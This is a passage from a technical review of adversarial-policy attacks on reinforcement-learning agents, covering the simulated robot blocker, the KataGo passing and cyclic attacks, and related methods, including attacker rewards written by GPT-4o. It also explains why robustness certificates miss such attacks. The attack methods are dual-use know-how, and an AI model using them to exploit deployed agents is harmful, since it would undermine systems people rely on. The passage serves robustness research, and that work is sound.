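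The 86% win rate comes from the best of five attackers. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) reran the method in the same game from eight starting points and got an average win rate only slightly above 50%. They attribute the difference to the choice of starting points, and choosing the best of five probably explains part of it too. A real attacker would also keep the best of several attempts, so 86% is a fair measure of the danger to this runner. But a typical training run produces a blocker that lies on the ground and wins about as often as a normal one.

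### Blindfolding the victim

A robot on the ground might still win by physical means, for example by being awkward to run around. Gleave and colleagues tested this by hiding the attacker from the victim.

The researchers left the trained runner's network unchanged but replaced the part of its observation that reports the blocker's position with fixed numbers, typical of where a blocker stands at the start of a game. The runner still received correct readings of its own body, but its observations showed a blocker that never moved. They then played this runner against the normal blocker and the same adversarial blocker as before, without retraining any of the players.

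| Runner | Games won by the normal blocker | Games won by the adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Blindfolded | 78% | 1% |

The normal blocker gets in the runner's way, and a runner who cannot see it cannot dodge it, so the runner loses many more games when blindfolded. Against the adversarial blocker, blindfolding the runner took it from losing 86% of games to winning 99%, so that blocker cannot have been winning mainly by getting in the way. Its body and policy were the same in both cases. The researchers changed only a set of numbers in the runner's input, so those numbers must cause most of the harm.

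This argument has a small gap. A blindfolded runner moves differently, so the adversarial blocker faces situations that it did not train for and may play worse. This can hardly explain the whole effect, though, because a robot that lies on the ground and touches nobody had little physical influence to begin with.

Blindfolding the runner perturbs its observations, and the perturbation δ is large whenever the blocker is far from its starting pose. The runner therefore loses to the adversarial blocker when δ is zero and beats it when δ is large. A certificate treats a larger δ as more dangerous, which is the reverse of what happens in this match-up.

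Gleave and colleagues contrast the runner with an ideal Bayesian agent, for whom free information never has negative value. They also point out that the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversarial blocker beats the sighted runner, the blindfolded runner beats the adversarial blocker, and the sighted runner does better than the blindfolded one against normal blockers. Self-play works best when players can be ranked from worst to best, because a player that beats its past versions has then improved in general. The lack of such a ranking here may be why hundreds of millions of steps of self-play did not remove the weakness.

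By a rough calculation from the table, a runner that blindfolded itself at random in a third of its games would win about 43% of games against the normal blocker (two thirds of 53% plus one third of 22%) and about 42% against the adversarial one (two thirds of 14% plus one third of 99%). Its worst-case win rate against these two opponents would be three times the sighted runner's. This does not give the best achievable worst case, because an attacker could also train against the mixture.

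Guo, Wu and colleagues repeated the blindfold test in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021), using attackers they had trained by Gleave and colleagues' method. They set the victim's readings of its opponent to zero instead of a typical starting position. The runner's win rate rose from 48% to 97%, and the kicker's from 45% to 97%.

In the two sumo games, the blindfold did not help the victims win. The humanoid wrestler's win rate fell from 34% to 12%. Many of its wins became draws, and its losses hardly changed (35% and 32%). The four-legged wrestler's wins fell from 57% to 37% and its losses from 9% to 5%. Guo and colleagues kept the original draw rule and chose the victims that had resisted the older attack best, so their sumo results are not directly comparable with Gleave and colleagues'. The strong evidence that the attack harms victims through what they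 observe comes from the two games in which the attacker lies down, because a kneeling sumo wrestler may simply be hard to knock over.

### Strange opponents without training

The runner had trained against blockers that stood, so perhaps any unfamiliar opponent would have disrupted it and the attacker's training added nothing. To check this, Gleave and colleagues tested the victims against two untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints.

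In You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, these opponents won less than 1% of the time. A humanoid with no force in its joints collapses, and the runner nearly always got past it. But the runner lost 86% of its games to an opponent that also lay on the ground, but whose movements an attacker had optimised against it. Random opponents also pushed the activity inside the victims' networks almost as far from normal as adversarial ones did. An unfamiliar observation was therefore not enough to beat the runner.

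In Kick and Defend, by contrast, the random and motionless goalkeepers won between 30% and 50% of games. A goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, but Guo and colleagues' blindfold result makes it less likely that these kickers simply miss often. Once their kicker could no longer see a goalkeeper on the ground, it scored in 97% of games, which suggests that it shoots reliably when nothing distracts it. If the other kickers are similar, much of the harm in this game comes simply from the opponent behaving strangely, and training the attacker adds the rest.

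### How many inputs the attacker controls

Image classifiers tend to be easier to fool when their inputs consist of more numbers. Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims are likewise easier to fool when the opponent can influence more of the numbers they observe. The victim observes 24 numbers that describe its opponent's joints in Sumo Humans, and 15 in Sumo Ants. The attackers won far less often in Sumo Ants, as the hypothesis predicts.

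However, the two games differ in more than the number of inputs to the robot's network. A four-legged robot is harder to topple than a two-legged one, whatever those inputs are. It also moves differently and faces an opponent with a different body. With only two kinds of robot, nobody can tell which of these differences matters.

The blindfold results from Guo and colleagues are another reason for doubt. If the 24 numbers had made the humanoid wrestler vulnerable, hiding all of them should have protected it, but it lost almost as many games as before. A cleaner experiment would keep the humanoid body and hide a varying share of the 24 numbers, preferably in You Shall Not Pass, where the observation clearly matters.

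### Attacks that aim at the victim's decisions

The attacker's reward in these first experiments depends only on who won, so it does not indicate where the victim is weak. Several later methods give the attacker hints about these weaknesses.

Wu and colleagues reward the attacker for changing what the victim does. To the usual PPO objective, they add the term

λ · (‖â − a‖ − ‖ô − o‖).

Here o and a are the victim's next observation and action in a recorded game. The values with hats are predictions of what the victim would have observed and done if the attacker had moved differently. The attacker thus looks for moves that change the victim's observation a little and its action a lot. The weight λ is larger when the victim's choice depends more on the attacker. The researchers estimate this dependence with methods for explaining neural networks.

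The attacker trains one network to imitate the victim and another to predict the victim's next observation, so it does not need the victim's own network. Using the real network instead of the imitation made almost no difference. But the attacker must know what the victim observes and does.

In You Shall Not Pass, the new attackers won about 60% of games on average, compared with 50% for the older method, and they reached 50% after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. The explanation methods seem to matter, because random weights lowered the win rate to about 40%. In simulated Pong, the new attackers won every game against a victim trained by self-play, compared with 90% for the older method.

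This attack comes closest in this section to what the certificates cover, because it favors small changes to the observation. If a per-step certificate covered those changes, the victim's action would stay the same, and the added term would give the attacker no useful guidance. But the attacker would still be rewarded for winning and could keep searching for larger changes.

### Games that are not zero-sum

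In a zero-sum game, an attacker that maximises its own reward also minimises the victim's. Most video games are not zero-sum. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, players may earn reward for collecting resources as well as for winning, so an attacker can increase its own reward without reducing the victim's.

Guo and colleagues therefore train the attacker to maximise the difference between its own expected reward and the victim's. In a strictly zero-sum game, this is equivalent to maximising the attacker's own expected reward. They prove that an idealised version of their training procedure never reduces this difference from one update to the next, but in practice they use an approximation.

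Guo and colleagues' StarCraft II victim was a trained agent that beat all of the game's built-in players more than 94% of the time. The new attacker won 98% of games against it, compared with 31% for an attacker trained by the older method. Because the older method was meant to hurt the victim, a fairer comparison might reward the attacker only for the victim's losses. The researchers tried that too, and the resulting attacker hardly ever won or drew. The two sides start in opposite corners of a large map, and by the time an attacker without an army finds the victim's base, the victim has already built an army.

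The newer attacker's 98% win rate in StarCraft probably does not come mainly from confusing the victim. When the attacker was hidden from the victim, the victim avoided defeat in 24% of games instead of 2%. Hiding the older attacker raised that figure from 64% to 98%. Guo and colleagues suggest that their attacker may win through stronger play. In Sumo Ants, their attacker learned to use the draw rule by jumping to the ground before the victim could touch it, and so avoided losing in about 88% of games.

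Two smaller experiments in the same work concern how much access an attacker needs. In the first, some attackers trained only against mediocre victims, which had gone through less self-play and won 18% of games against the finished ones. In You Shall Not Pass, such an attacker still won 77% of games against the well-trained runner, so an attacker may be able to practise on a weaker agent. In the second, the victim switched at random between two policies from one round to the next, and the attack still worked. The runner that blindfolds itself in a third of its games may also be vulnerable, since an attacker can train against a random mixture just as it can against a single policy.

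### Rewards written by a language model

In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the hint about the victim's weaknesses comes from GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model. GPT-4o receives a description of the game and writes four possible reward functions, each of which is used to train an attacker for a while. It then compares the results, picks the best reward function and writes four new ones based on it, and four rounds of this were enough.

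A second stage looks for the moments when a mistake harms the victim most. In You Shall Not Pass, forcing the runner to act randomly at such moments raised its failure rate from 52% to 79%, while the same number of random actions at arbitrary moments raised it only to 57%. The attacker then gets extra reward for causing large changes in the victim's action at these critical moments, much as in Wu and colleagues' method.

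The table compares the three methods with reruns of Gleave and colleagues' attack by the same researchers.

| Work | Game | Attacker's success, new method | Attacker's success, Gleave and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | You Shall Not Pass | 60% | 50% |
| Wu and colleagues | Pong | 100% | 90% |
| Guo and colleagues | You Shall Not Pass | 74% | 52% |
| Guo and colleagues | StarCraft II | 98% | 31% |
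| Jiang and colleagues | You Shall Not Pass | 85% | 51% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Sumo Humans | 65% | 37% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Merging onto a motorway | 60% | 33% |

When an attacker succeeds more often, some of the improvement may come from ordinary skill rather than from finding a deeper flaw in the victim. For example, the reward that GPT-4o wrote for Sumo Humans includes points for staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, all of which are good tactics in any wrestling match.

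### Bystanders as attackers

The attackers in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) are neutral third parties rather than opponents of the victims. They include soldiers who belong to neither army in StarCraft II and other cars on a simulated road. The attackers do not know the victims' reward, and are themselves rewarded when the victims suffer damage or their task is delayed. They cannot observe the whole environment during a game, so a network with memory estimates the reward of each step from what they can see.

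The victims' success rates fell sharply. In a StarCraft battle between two armies of eight, the victims won 95% of games without the bystanders and 8% with them. In a larger battle with mixed units, they went from 96% to 0%. On a motorway with three victim cars, three attacking cars and two others, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12%. A single victim car at an intersection succeeded in 72% of runs without an attack and 28% with one.

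These rates do not distinguish victims that were confused from victims that were blocked. Three hostile cars can probably block one victim whatever its policy, so even the best possible driver might fail. The experiments do show that the other party need not be an opponent in the usual sense. Other drivers on a road, like the paddle in Pong, are part of the environment that a certificate assumes as given.

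### What a simulator can settle

One blocker beats this runner 86% of the time, so no guarantee over all opponents could promise the runner more than about a 14% chance of winning. This limit doesn't depend on how realistic the simulator is, because the claim concerns this runner in this game. The simulator also makes the blindfold experiment possible, since researchers can replace only the numbers that describe the opponent and play a thousand games. They could not do this with a pedestrian and a self-driving car on a public road.

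The victims performed well on average against normal and random opponents. A tester who picked opponents by hand would probably never have tried a robot writhing on the floor, because it does not look dangerous to a human. Gleave therefore recommends training attackers against any safety-critical policy before anyone relies on it.

It is harder to say how often such weaknesses would matter outside a simulator. The attackers played millions of steps against an exact copy of the victim, whereas someone practising against a real robot would need time, access and spare parts. The simulated victims also receive their opponent's joint positions directly. A real robot would usually have to estimate them from camera images, and its estimate for a contorted body on the ground might well be wrong. Errors in the observation would then mix with errors in the robot's response to it.

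The victims in Gleave and colleagues' experiments also had no certificates. Their defeats confirm that accurate observations can cause a policy to fail, but the experiments did not test a certified policy against the same attackers. A network trained to respond smoothly might have ignored some of the blocker's contortions, or it might have failed in some new way.

Finally, the victims may not be very good players. The layers that Gleave and colleagues recorded in each victim's network contain only 128 units in total, and the evidence of the victims' skill comes from games against other simulated robots. You Shall Not Pass has no human champions, so there is no outside standard for judging them. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that stronger players would not fall over when they see an opponent lying on the floor.

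## Controlled experiments with superhuman Go programs

Go programs can be judged against human champions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019. It was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and professional players use it to analyse their games. The researchers trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though human beginners can beat that opponent.

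### The rules that matter here

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones never move. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the group is captured and removed from the board. A lone stone in the open has four liberties, so capturing it takes four enemy stones.

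A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty intersection that only their stones enclose. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, and the half point rules out draws.

Before counting, human players agree on which stones are "dead", meaning that their owner could not save them if play went on, and remove them. The experiments used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a rule set for computers that has no such step. The software removes a dead stone only if the group around it would be safe even if that group's owner passed for the rest of the game. Otherwise the stone counts, and the empty area around it scores for nobody. A player who wants those points has to capture the stone before the game ends.

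### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network receives the board, the recent moves and the rule settings. It outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Without search, KataGo picks its move from the move probabilities. Wang and colleagues estimate that it then plays like a weak professional.

With search, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations. Each visit starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates this position and adds it to the tree. On the way down, KataGo chooses among its own moves by taking the one with the highest value of

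V + α · P · √N / (1 + n).

V is the estimated chance of winning, averaged over all the positions examined after the move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N counts the visits to all moves from the position, n counts those to this move, and α is a constant. For the opponent's moves, KataGo uses the same network and searches for the reply that is worst for KataGo. After the last visit, it usually plays the move with the most visits.

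Suppose that α is 1 and N is 100. Move A has V = 0.6, P = 0.5 and 80 visits, so it scores 0.66. Move B has V = 0.5, P = 0.4 and 20 visits, so it scores 0.69 and gets the next visit. Suppose also that the only winning move is a third one, to which the network gives a probability of 0.001, making its second term 0.01. Since this move has no visits yet, KataGo fills in a V no higher than the average for the position, here 0.58, so the move scores at most 0.59 and is not visited next. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that search becomes much less efficient when the network gives the best move too low a probability.

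In ordinary games, search makes KataGo much stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that it overtakes the best humans at about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its estimated rating is more than 600 points above the world's top player's, so it should win about 97% of their games.

### Training an attacker against a frozen KataGo

As in Gleave and colleagues' experiments, the attacker makes only legal moves against a victim whose weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues also let the attacker run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but not see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access.

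The method adapts KataGo's training procedure. KataGo learned by playing against itself, but the attacker trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learns only from its own turns, because its purpose is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its network starts from random weights and is much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40.

The attacker also uses KataGo's network in its search. Whenever the search tree reaches a position where KataGo is to move, the search runs this network on the position and draws a reply from the resulting probabilities. An ordinary search would use the attacker's own network, which would predict KataGo's replies poorly. Using KataGo's network lets the attacker find moves that a good reply would refute but that work against the reply KataGo is likely to give. The attackers in the simulated sports could not look ahead in this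 way.

These predictions are nearly exact when KataGo plays without search, but they underestimate its strength when it searches. A more accurate variant runs KataGo's full search at each of these points, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so the researchers relied mainly on the faster version. Their attackers usually made 600 visits per move, and more visits did not help.

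An attacker starting from random weights would lose every game against the finished KataGo and have no wins to learn from, so the researchers used a curriculum of progressively stronger opponents. KataGo's developers have published versions from its whole training history, so the attacker could start against an early one and move on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. For the second attack described below, the researchers then let the final version search, increasing its search from 2 visits per move to 131,072.

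Wang and colleagues tracked computing power as well as win rate, because someone could also beat KataGo by training a better Go program for longer, and that would not reveal a flaw in KataGo.

### The passing attack

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Training it took about 20 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing power that went into KataGo, which the researchers estimate at 15,881 V100 days or more.

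The attacker encloses a small territory in one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is far ahead. A human would call these stones dead. KataGo passes without capturing them, and the attacker passes too, which ends the game. The attacker scores its corner, while its scattered stones prevent KataGo from scoring most of the empty points around them.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. In the other three it did not pass, and it won. After KataGo's last move before the end, its network always estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The attacker's network estimated its own chances at 98.6%, almost exactly its true win rate, so a neural network can evaluate such positions correctly. The researchers suspect that KataGo's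 network failed to do so because the games were very unlike its self-play games.

An earlier version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The strongest network did much better against random moves, but a trained attacker beat it nearly every time.

A little search stops the passing attack. Against KataGo with 8 visits per move, the attacker won 15% of games using the prediction method that needs less compute and 88% using the more accurate one. At 32 visits, it won no games.

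### The dispute about scoring

Lan and colleagues object that people normally apply the Tromp-Taylor rules only after capturing all dead stones. They argue that the attacker has lost if the final position is judged realistically. The first version of Wang and colleagues' paper contained only the passing attack, so this objection would have undermined its main result.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. KataGo has optional features that make it pass earlier, as a human would, but the researchers had switched them off. The network also receives the rule settings as input. These rules were at least as common in its training games as any other set, although Wu estimates that they accounted for only between a few per cent and 20% of the games.

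The passing attack doesn't show that KataGo misjudges Go as people play it, and it wouldn't help a human opponent in a club game. But KataGo's task was to win under the stated rules, and its network estimated that it was almost certain to win in positions where it was about to lose under those rules. A user who relied on that estimate would have been badly misled.

The researchers also answered the objection experimentally by patching KataGo so that it could pass only when its remaining legal moves all lay inside its own completely safe territory. The patch hardly affected its strength, as the patched version won 46% of 1,000 games against the original. The passing attacker lost all 1,600 games against the patched version.

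The patch prevents the program from passing in some standoffs where passing is the right move because whoever moves first loses stones. One attacker, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up such standoffs. In one position the researchers analysed, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, but the patched version plays on and loses by 25.5. An attack on the patched version might work only because of the patch, so the researchers also had to test their next attacker on the original.

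### The cyclic attack

Training a new attacker against the patched KataGo produced a different strategy, in which the attacker captures a large group in the ordinary way. This strategy does not depend on passing or on how dead stones are counted.

The attacker begins by placing a small square of stones in one quarter of the board. Any experienced player would consider these stones dead. KataGo surrounds them with a closed ring of its own stones. Meanwhile, the attacker plays near the edges elsewhere, leaving most of the centre to KataGo, and then gradually builds a second wall around the outside of the ring. The ring now has enemy stones inside and outside, and unless KataGo breaks through one side or the other, the attacker can fill the ring's liberties one by one and capture it.

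A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. By move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human would also have preferred its position. The attacker started on the square at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Up to move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The expert thought even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. After move 189 the ring was lost, and the remaining 109 moves did not change the result.

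In most games of this kind, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the end. It often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

### What KataGo misjudges

The network probably misjudges how safe a ring is. Wu suggests that it counts a group's liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, this information can travel all the way round to where it started, and the network cannot detect that it has already counted it. It might then count six or nine liberties for a ring that has three. Rings are rare in normal games, so self-play would have done little to correct the error.

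Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the error inside the network, though they did not test this explanation directly. They took positions with a complete ring and broke the ring by changing the colour of one or two stones or by moving one stone to a neighbouring point. They chose changes that did not affect the best moves, the safety of each group or the likely winner. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the original and altered positions very differently.

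The researchers then compared the network's internal activity in the two positions. Each layer computes 256 channels, each a grid with one number per point on the board. In the 26th layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, two or three channels differed across the whole board, while earlier layers showed nothing similar. The same channels stood out in all three pairs of positions, though more weakly in a pair where the ring was safe anyway. When they changed a stone in a position whose ring was already broken, these channels showed nothing unusual.

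The channels therefore seem to respond to whether a ring is closed. This fits Wu's explanation, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the activity might also result from an error earlier in the network. To settle this, somebody would have to alter the channels and check whether KataGo then evaluates rings correctly.

The attacker builds rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and it wins only on those boards, which is further evidence that the ring is essential. The passing attack, by contrast, works on every size the researchers tried, down to 7 by 7.

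### Win rates against more search

The attacker made 600 visits per move in all the following matches.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

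The attacker does at least as well against the original as against the patched version, so it is not exploiting the patch. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so the true rate probably lies between 58% and 84%. To finish these games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran 1,024 parts of the search in parallel, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker than it would be with 10 million visits made one after another. Even so, this is far more search than anyone normally uses. A single move at that setting takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

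Training the attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, about a hundred times as much as the passing attack used. Most of it went to KataGo's own search during the later training games. An earlier version of the same attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, already won 94% of games against the patched version with 4,096 visits.

Search does help KataGo to some extent. The Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and picked the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

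However, the attacker also adapts to search. An early version of its strategy targeted large groups with few liberties, which KataGo could still save until just before the capture, and it almost never beat KataGo at 4,096 visits. Later in training, the attacker set traps that KataGo had to escape earlier. KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture of the ring in 25 of the attacker's wins against KataGo with less search, and 8.4 moves before it in 25 wins against KataGo with 10 million visits. KataGo has to look further ahead to discover such a trap, and until it does, it relies on a network that rates the ring as safe. Even with a billion visits per position, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five additional positions tested, which came from games it had lost with a million visits per move.

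### Why losing to beginners matters

The cyclic attacker beats KataGo even though it is the weaker Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the attacker by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. In a month of public play on an online server, it played more than 2,300 games and got a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

The results form a cycle, in which a novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the novice. A player generally stronger than KataGo would not lose to a novice, so the attacker's wins must come from something specific to KataGo that the novice does not share. Gleave and colleagues found a similar cycle among their simulated robots. Wang and colleagues note that, according to earlier research, such cycles should become less common in games like Go as the players get stronger.

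The comparison is not entirely fair to the attacker, because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the humans' moves. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since their attackers often did poorly even against other versions of KataGo. For example, as the cyclic attacker learned to beat later versions, it won less often against the earliest version in its curriculum. That weak version makes many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happen to save its stones.

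At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 2.7% of its games against this attacker. A perfect player who played each colour equally often would win at least half, so KataGo's exploitability, measured in win rate, is at least about 47 percentage points.

### Correct input, wrong move

In all these games, KataGo received the exact position. Go hides nothing from the players, and the software passes on every stone and every recent move without error. The players had placed every stone legally, and KataGo itself had placed all the stones of the ring. The perturbation δ was thus zero at every move, as it was for the simulated runner.

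Unlike the runner, KataGo could also search ahead. Its search applies the real rules, so every continuation in its tree could have happened in the game. The errors were in the network's estimates of who would win and which moves were worth searching. A per-step certificate for KataGo's choice just before move 189 would only have guaranteed that it played the same losing move under small perturbations of its observation.

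Lan and colleagues' attack on Go programs alters the input by adding one or two meaningless stones to a recorded position. A standard certificate could in principle cover this change. Wang and colleagues object that the altered record makes it look as if the program had chosen a pointless move, and that an attacker who could dictate the program's moves would have easier ways to win.

### Other programs

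The ring also works, though much less often, against programs that the attacker never trained on. Wang and colleagues played the attacker against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Both programs searched heavily, with up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF OpenGo. The best human players almost never beat these programs, and a beginner-level opponent would normally have no chance.

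The attacker was at a disadvantage in these games because its search predicted KataGo's replies, and the other programs often played different moves. Its low win rates therefore do not show that those programs evaluate rings better than KataGo does. People who learned the strategy from the attacker's games have since beaten several programs with it. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) used new forms of the strategy against versions of KataGo trained to resist it.

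*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) describes a very similar attack, developed independently at DeepMind. The victims were replicas of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo builds on. The attacker's search again uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. Without a curriculum, the attacker won about 20% of games against one replica and 40% against another, both using 800 visits per move. The researchers then added a curriculum that raised the victim's search in steps from 1 visit to 800, and report win rates of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the training curves as showing a 90% win rate against a victim without search and 65% against one with 800 visits.

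Nobody knows exactly how strong these victims were, since they never played against humans or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated their strength through chains of other programs, and the estimates ranged from the level of a top-300 player in the world to slightly better than any human. The KataGo results are stronger evidence in this respect, because KataGo is clearly superhuman at 4,096 visits.

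Timbers and colleagues compared two victims directly, in a way that Wang and colleagues did not. The victims were replicas that differed only in how their networks learned to estimate the chance of winning. The attacker beat one replica 40% of the time, yet that replica won about 77% of its games against the other. A developer who chose between them by having them play each other would have picked the one that was easier to exploit.

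## Measurements: how far opponent-made observations lie from ordinary ones

The simulated runner and KataGo both lost while their input was correct. Gleave and colleagues call the observations created by an adversarial policy "natural" because the opponent causes them by acting in the environment. But "natural" can mean three things, and only one of them concerns distance.

### Possible, truthful and familiar observations

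An observation is possible if the environment's dynamics can produce it. It is truthful if it correctly reports the environment's current state. It is familiar if the agent often received similar observations during training.

| Observation | Possible | Truthful | Familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera frame with faint noise on every pixel | Usually not | No | Nearly |
| Old camera frame, replayed by an attacker | Yes | No | Yes |
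| Blocker writhing on the ground | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kicker who leans right and then shoots left | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The adversary in the model of Zhang and colleagues resembles the attacker who replays a frame.

An opponent's moves can only produce states that are possible in the game. If the sensors report these states accurately, the perturbation is zero, however strange the scene looks. The states are often unfamiliar, though. One way to measure how unfamiliar a state is is to take its distance from the state that a normal opponent would have produced. A certificate centred on normal play can cover the adversarial opponent only if this distance is small.

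### Go positions have no close neighbours

Suppose that a Go program receives two numbers for each of the 361 points on the board. The first is 1 if the program has a stone there, the second is 1 if the opponent has one, and all other numbers are 0. (Real programs also receive the recent moves, which only adds to the distances below.)

Any two different positions then differ by exactly 1 in at least one number and by no more than 1 in any, so their ℓ∞ distance is always 1. A ball centred on one position contains no other position until its radius reaches 1, at which point it contains every position in the game.

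The ℓ2 distance between two positions at least grows with the number of entries that differ. Adding m stones changes m entries by 1 each, for a distance of √m. Moving a stone or changing its colour changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, for a distance of √2.

But no useful ℓ2 certificate follows. Suppose the program places a stone that captures nothing, and the opponent passes. The new position is at distance 1 from the old one in every ℓp norm. A certificate with a radius of 1 around the old position would require the program to play the same move again, on a point that is now occupied. A program that plays legally therefore has a certified radius below 1 at every such position, and a ball that small contains no other position, only inputs with fractions of stones.

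Guarantees on the total reward don't help much either. If the opponent places one extra stone early on and it stays on the board for the program's next 100 turns, the differences have a combined ℓ2 norm of √100 = 10. By Kumar and colleagues' formula, getting even a 74% guarantee from an original 95% would then require noise with a standard deviation of 10, on inputs that are all 0 or 1.

Distance is also a poor measure of how strange a position is. If two unrelated positions each have 75 black and 75 white stones, assumed for simplicity to be placed at random, they share about 31 stones and are about 15 apart in ℓ2 distance. Two ordinary games are that far apart by the middle of play, so a large distance from a recorded game does not indicate an attack. Some of the pairs of positions that Wang and colleagues used to study rings of stones are only √2 apart, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated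 the two positions very differently.

### Two meaningless stones

Lan and colleagues built the closest Go equivalent of a small perturbation ball. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that should not matter, and checked whether the program still judged the position correctly. A board with two added stones is √2 away from the original.

Most pairs of stones do matter, so the researchers needed a test of equivalence. They used an examiner, which was KataGo with 800 visits per move, and accepted an altered position only under these conditions:

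- The same player is to move, and the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning changes by at most 0.1.
- Each stone, taken alone, is worth no more than a pass, again within 0.1.
- Each stone lies inside territory that already belongs to one of the players, where humans can easily see that it is pointless.

The examiner runs on the same kind of network as the programs under attack, so the added stones might cause errors in its evaluations too. As a safeguard, the examiner also evaluates the altered position after the move that was best before the stones were added, and keeps the better of the two results.

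The table gives the share of games in which either of two kinds of mistake was found with up to two added stones. In the first, the program estimates the chance of winning about correctly in the original position but is off by at least 0.5 in the altered one. In the second, it chooses a good move in the original position but, in the altered one, a move that lowers its chance of winning by at least 0.5.

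| Program | Wrong estimate | Losing move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no search | 100% | 92% |
| Leela Zero, no search | 98% | 97% |
| ELF OpenGo, no search | 100% | 97% |
| CGI, no search | 100% | 96% |
| KataGo, 50 visits | 58% | 68% |

The last row covers only 19 games, so its percentages represent 11 and 13 successes. The paper's abstract gives 58% as the rate of losing moves, but its detailed results give that figure for wrong estimates. Search clearly helps against the attack. With 25 visits, the attack still produced a losing move in all 19 games, but with 50 visits, a single added stone did so in only 4.

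These percentages are the share of games in which at least one altered position works for the attack, not the chance that two stray stones confuse a program. Each game offers about 600,000 candidate positions. The search had to run KataGo's network on about 128,000 positions per game on average to find its losing moves, so harmful pairs are rare. Their rarity hardly matters for a certificate, which has to hold for every pair.

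Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could always tell that the program's new move was losing when it had played without search, but in only 70% of cases when it had searched, because those mistakes were subtler.

Part of the weakness comes from the networks' heavy reliance on where the last stone went, because the added stones appear in the record of recent moves as the last ones played. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's output over two orderings of the recent moves, the attack's success rate against KataGo without search fell from 84% to 58% for one added stone and from 100% to 89% for two.

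That detail bears on Wang and colleagues' objection that the altered record implies moves the program would not have made. Lan and colleagues append two actions to the game, one for each player, so even a single added stone implies that the program either wasted a turn on it or passed mid-game. The rules allow the position, but the program did not reach it through its own play. Lan and colleagues can fairly answer that a human can play sensibly from any legal position, and that a program should too. They also acknowledge that they have no systematic way of steering a program into the positions they found, which an opponent would have to do.

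Their set of altered positions is more sensible than a norm ball because it leaves out stones that change the right move, but it depends entirely on the examiner. In the cyclic attack, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, even with far more than 800 visits. An examiner built on KataGo would therefore probably class many of the attacker's decisive stones as meaningless.

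### A robot that lies down

For robots, distances between observations are continuous. The runner in You Shall Not Pass observes 24 numbers about the blocker, which matches the simulator's usual description of a humanoid, with three numbers for the torso's position, four for its orientation and 17 for joint angles. Gleave and colleagues do not list typical values, so the heights and poses in this calculation are assumptions.

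| Reading | Standing | Lying on its back | Difference |
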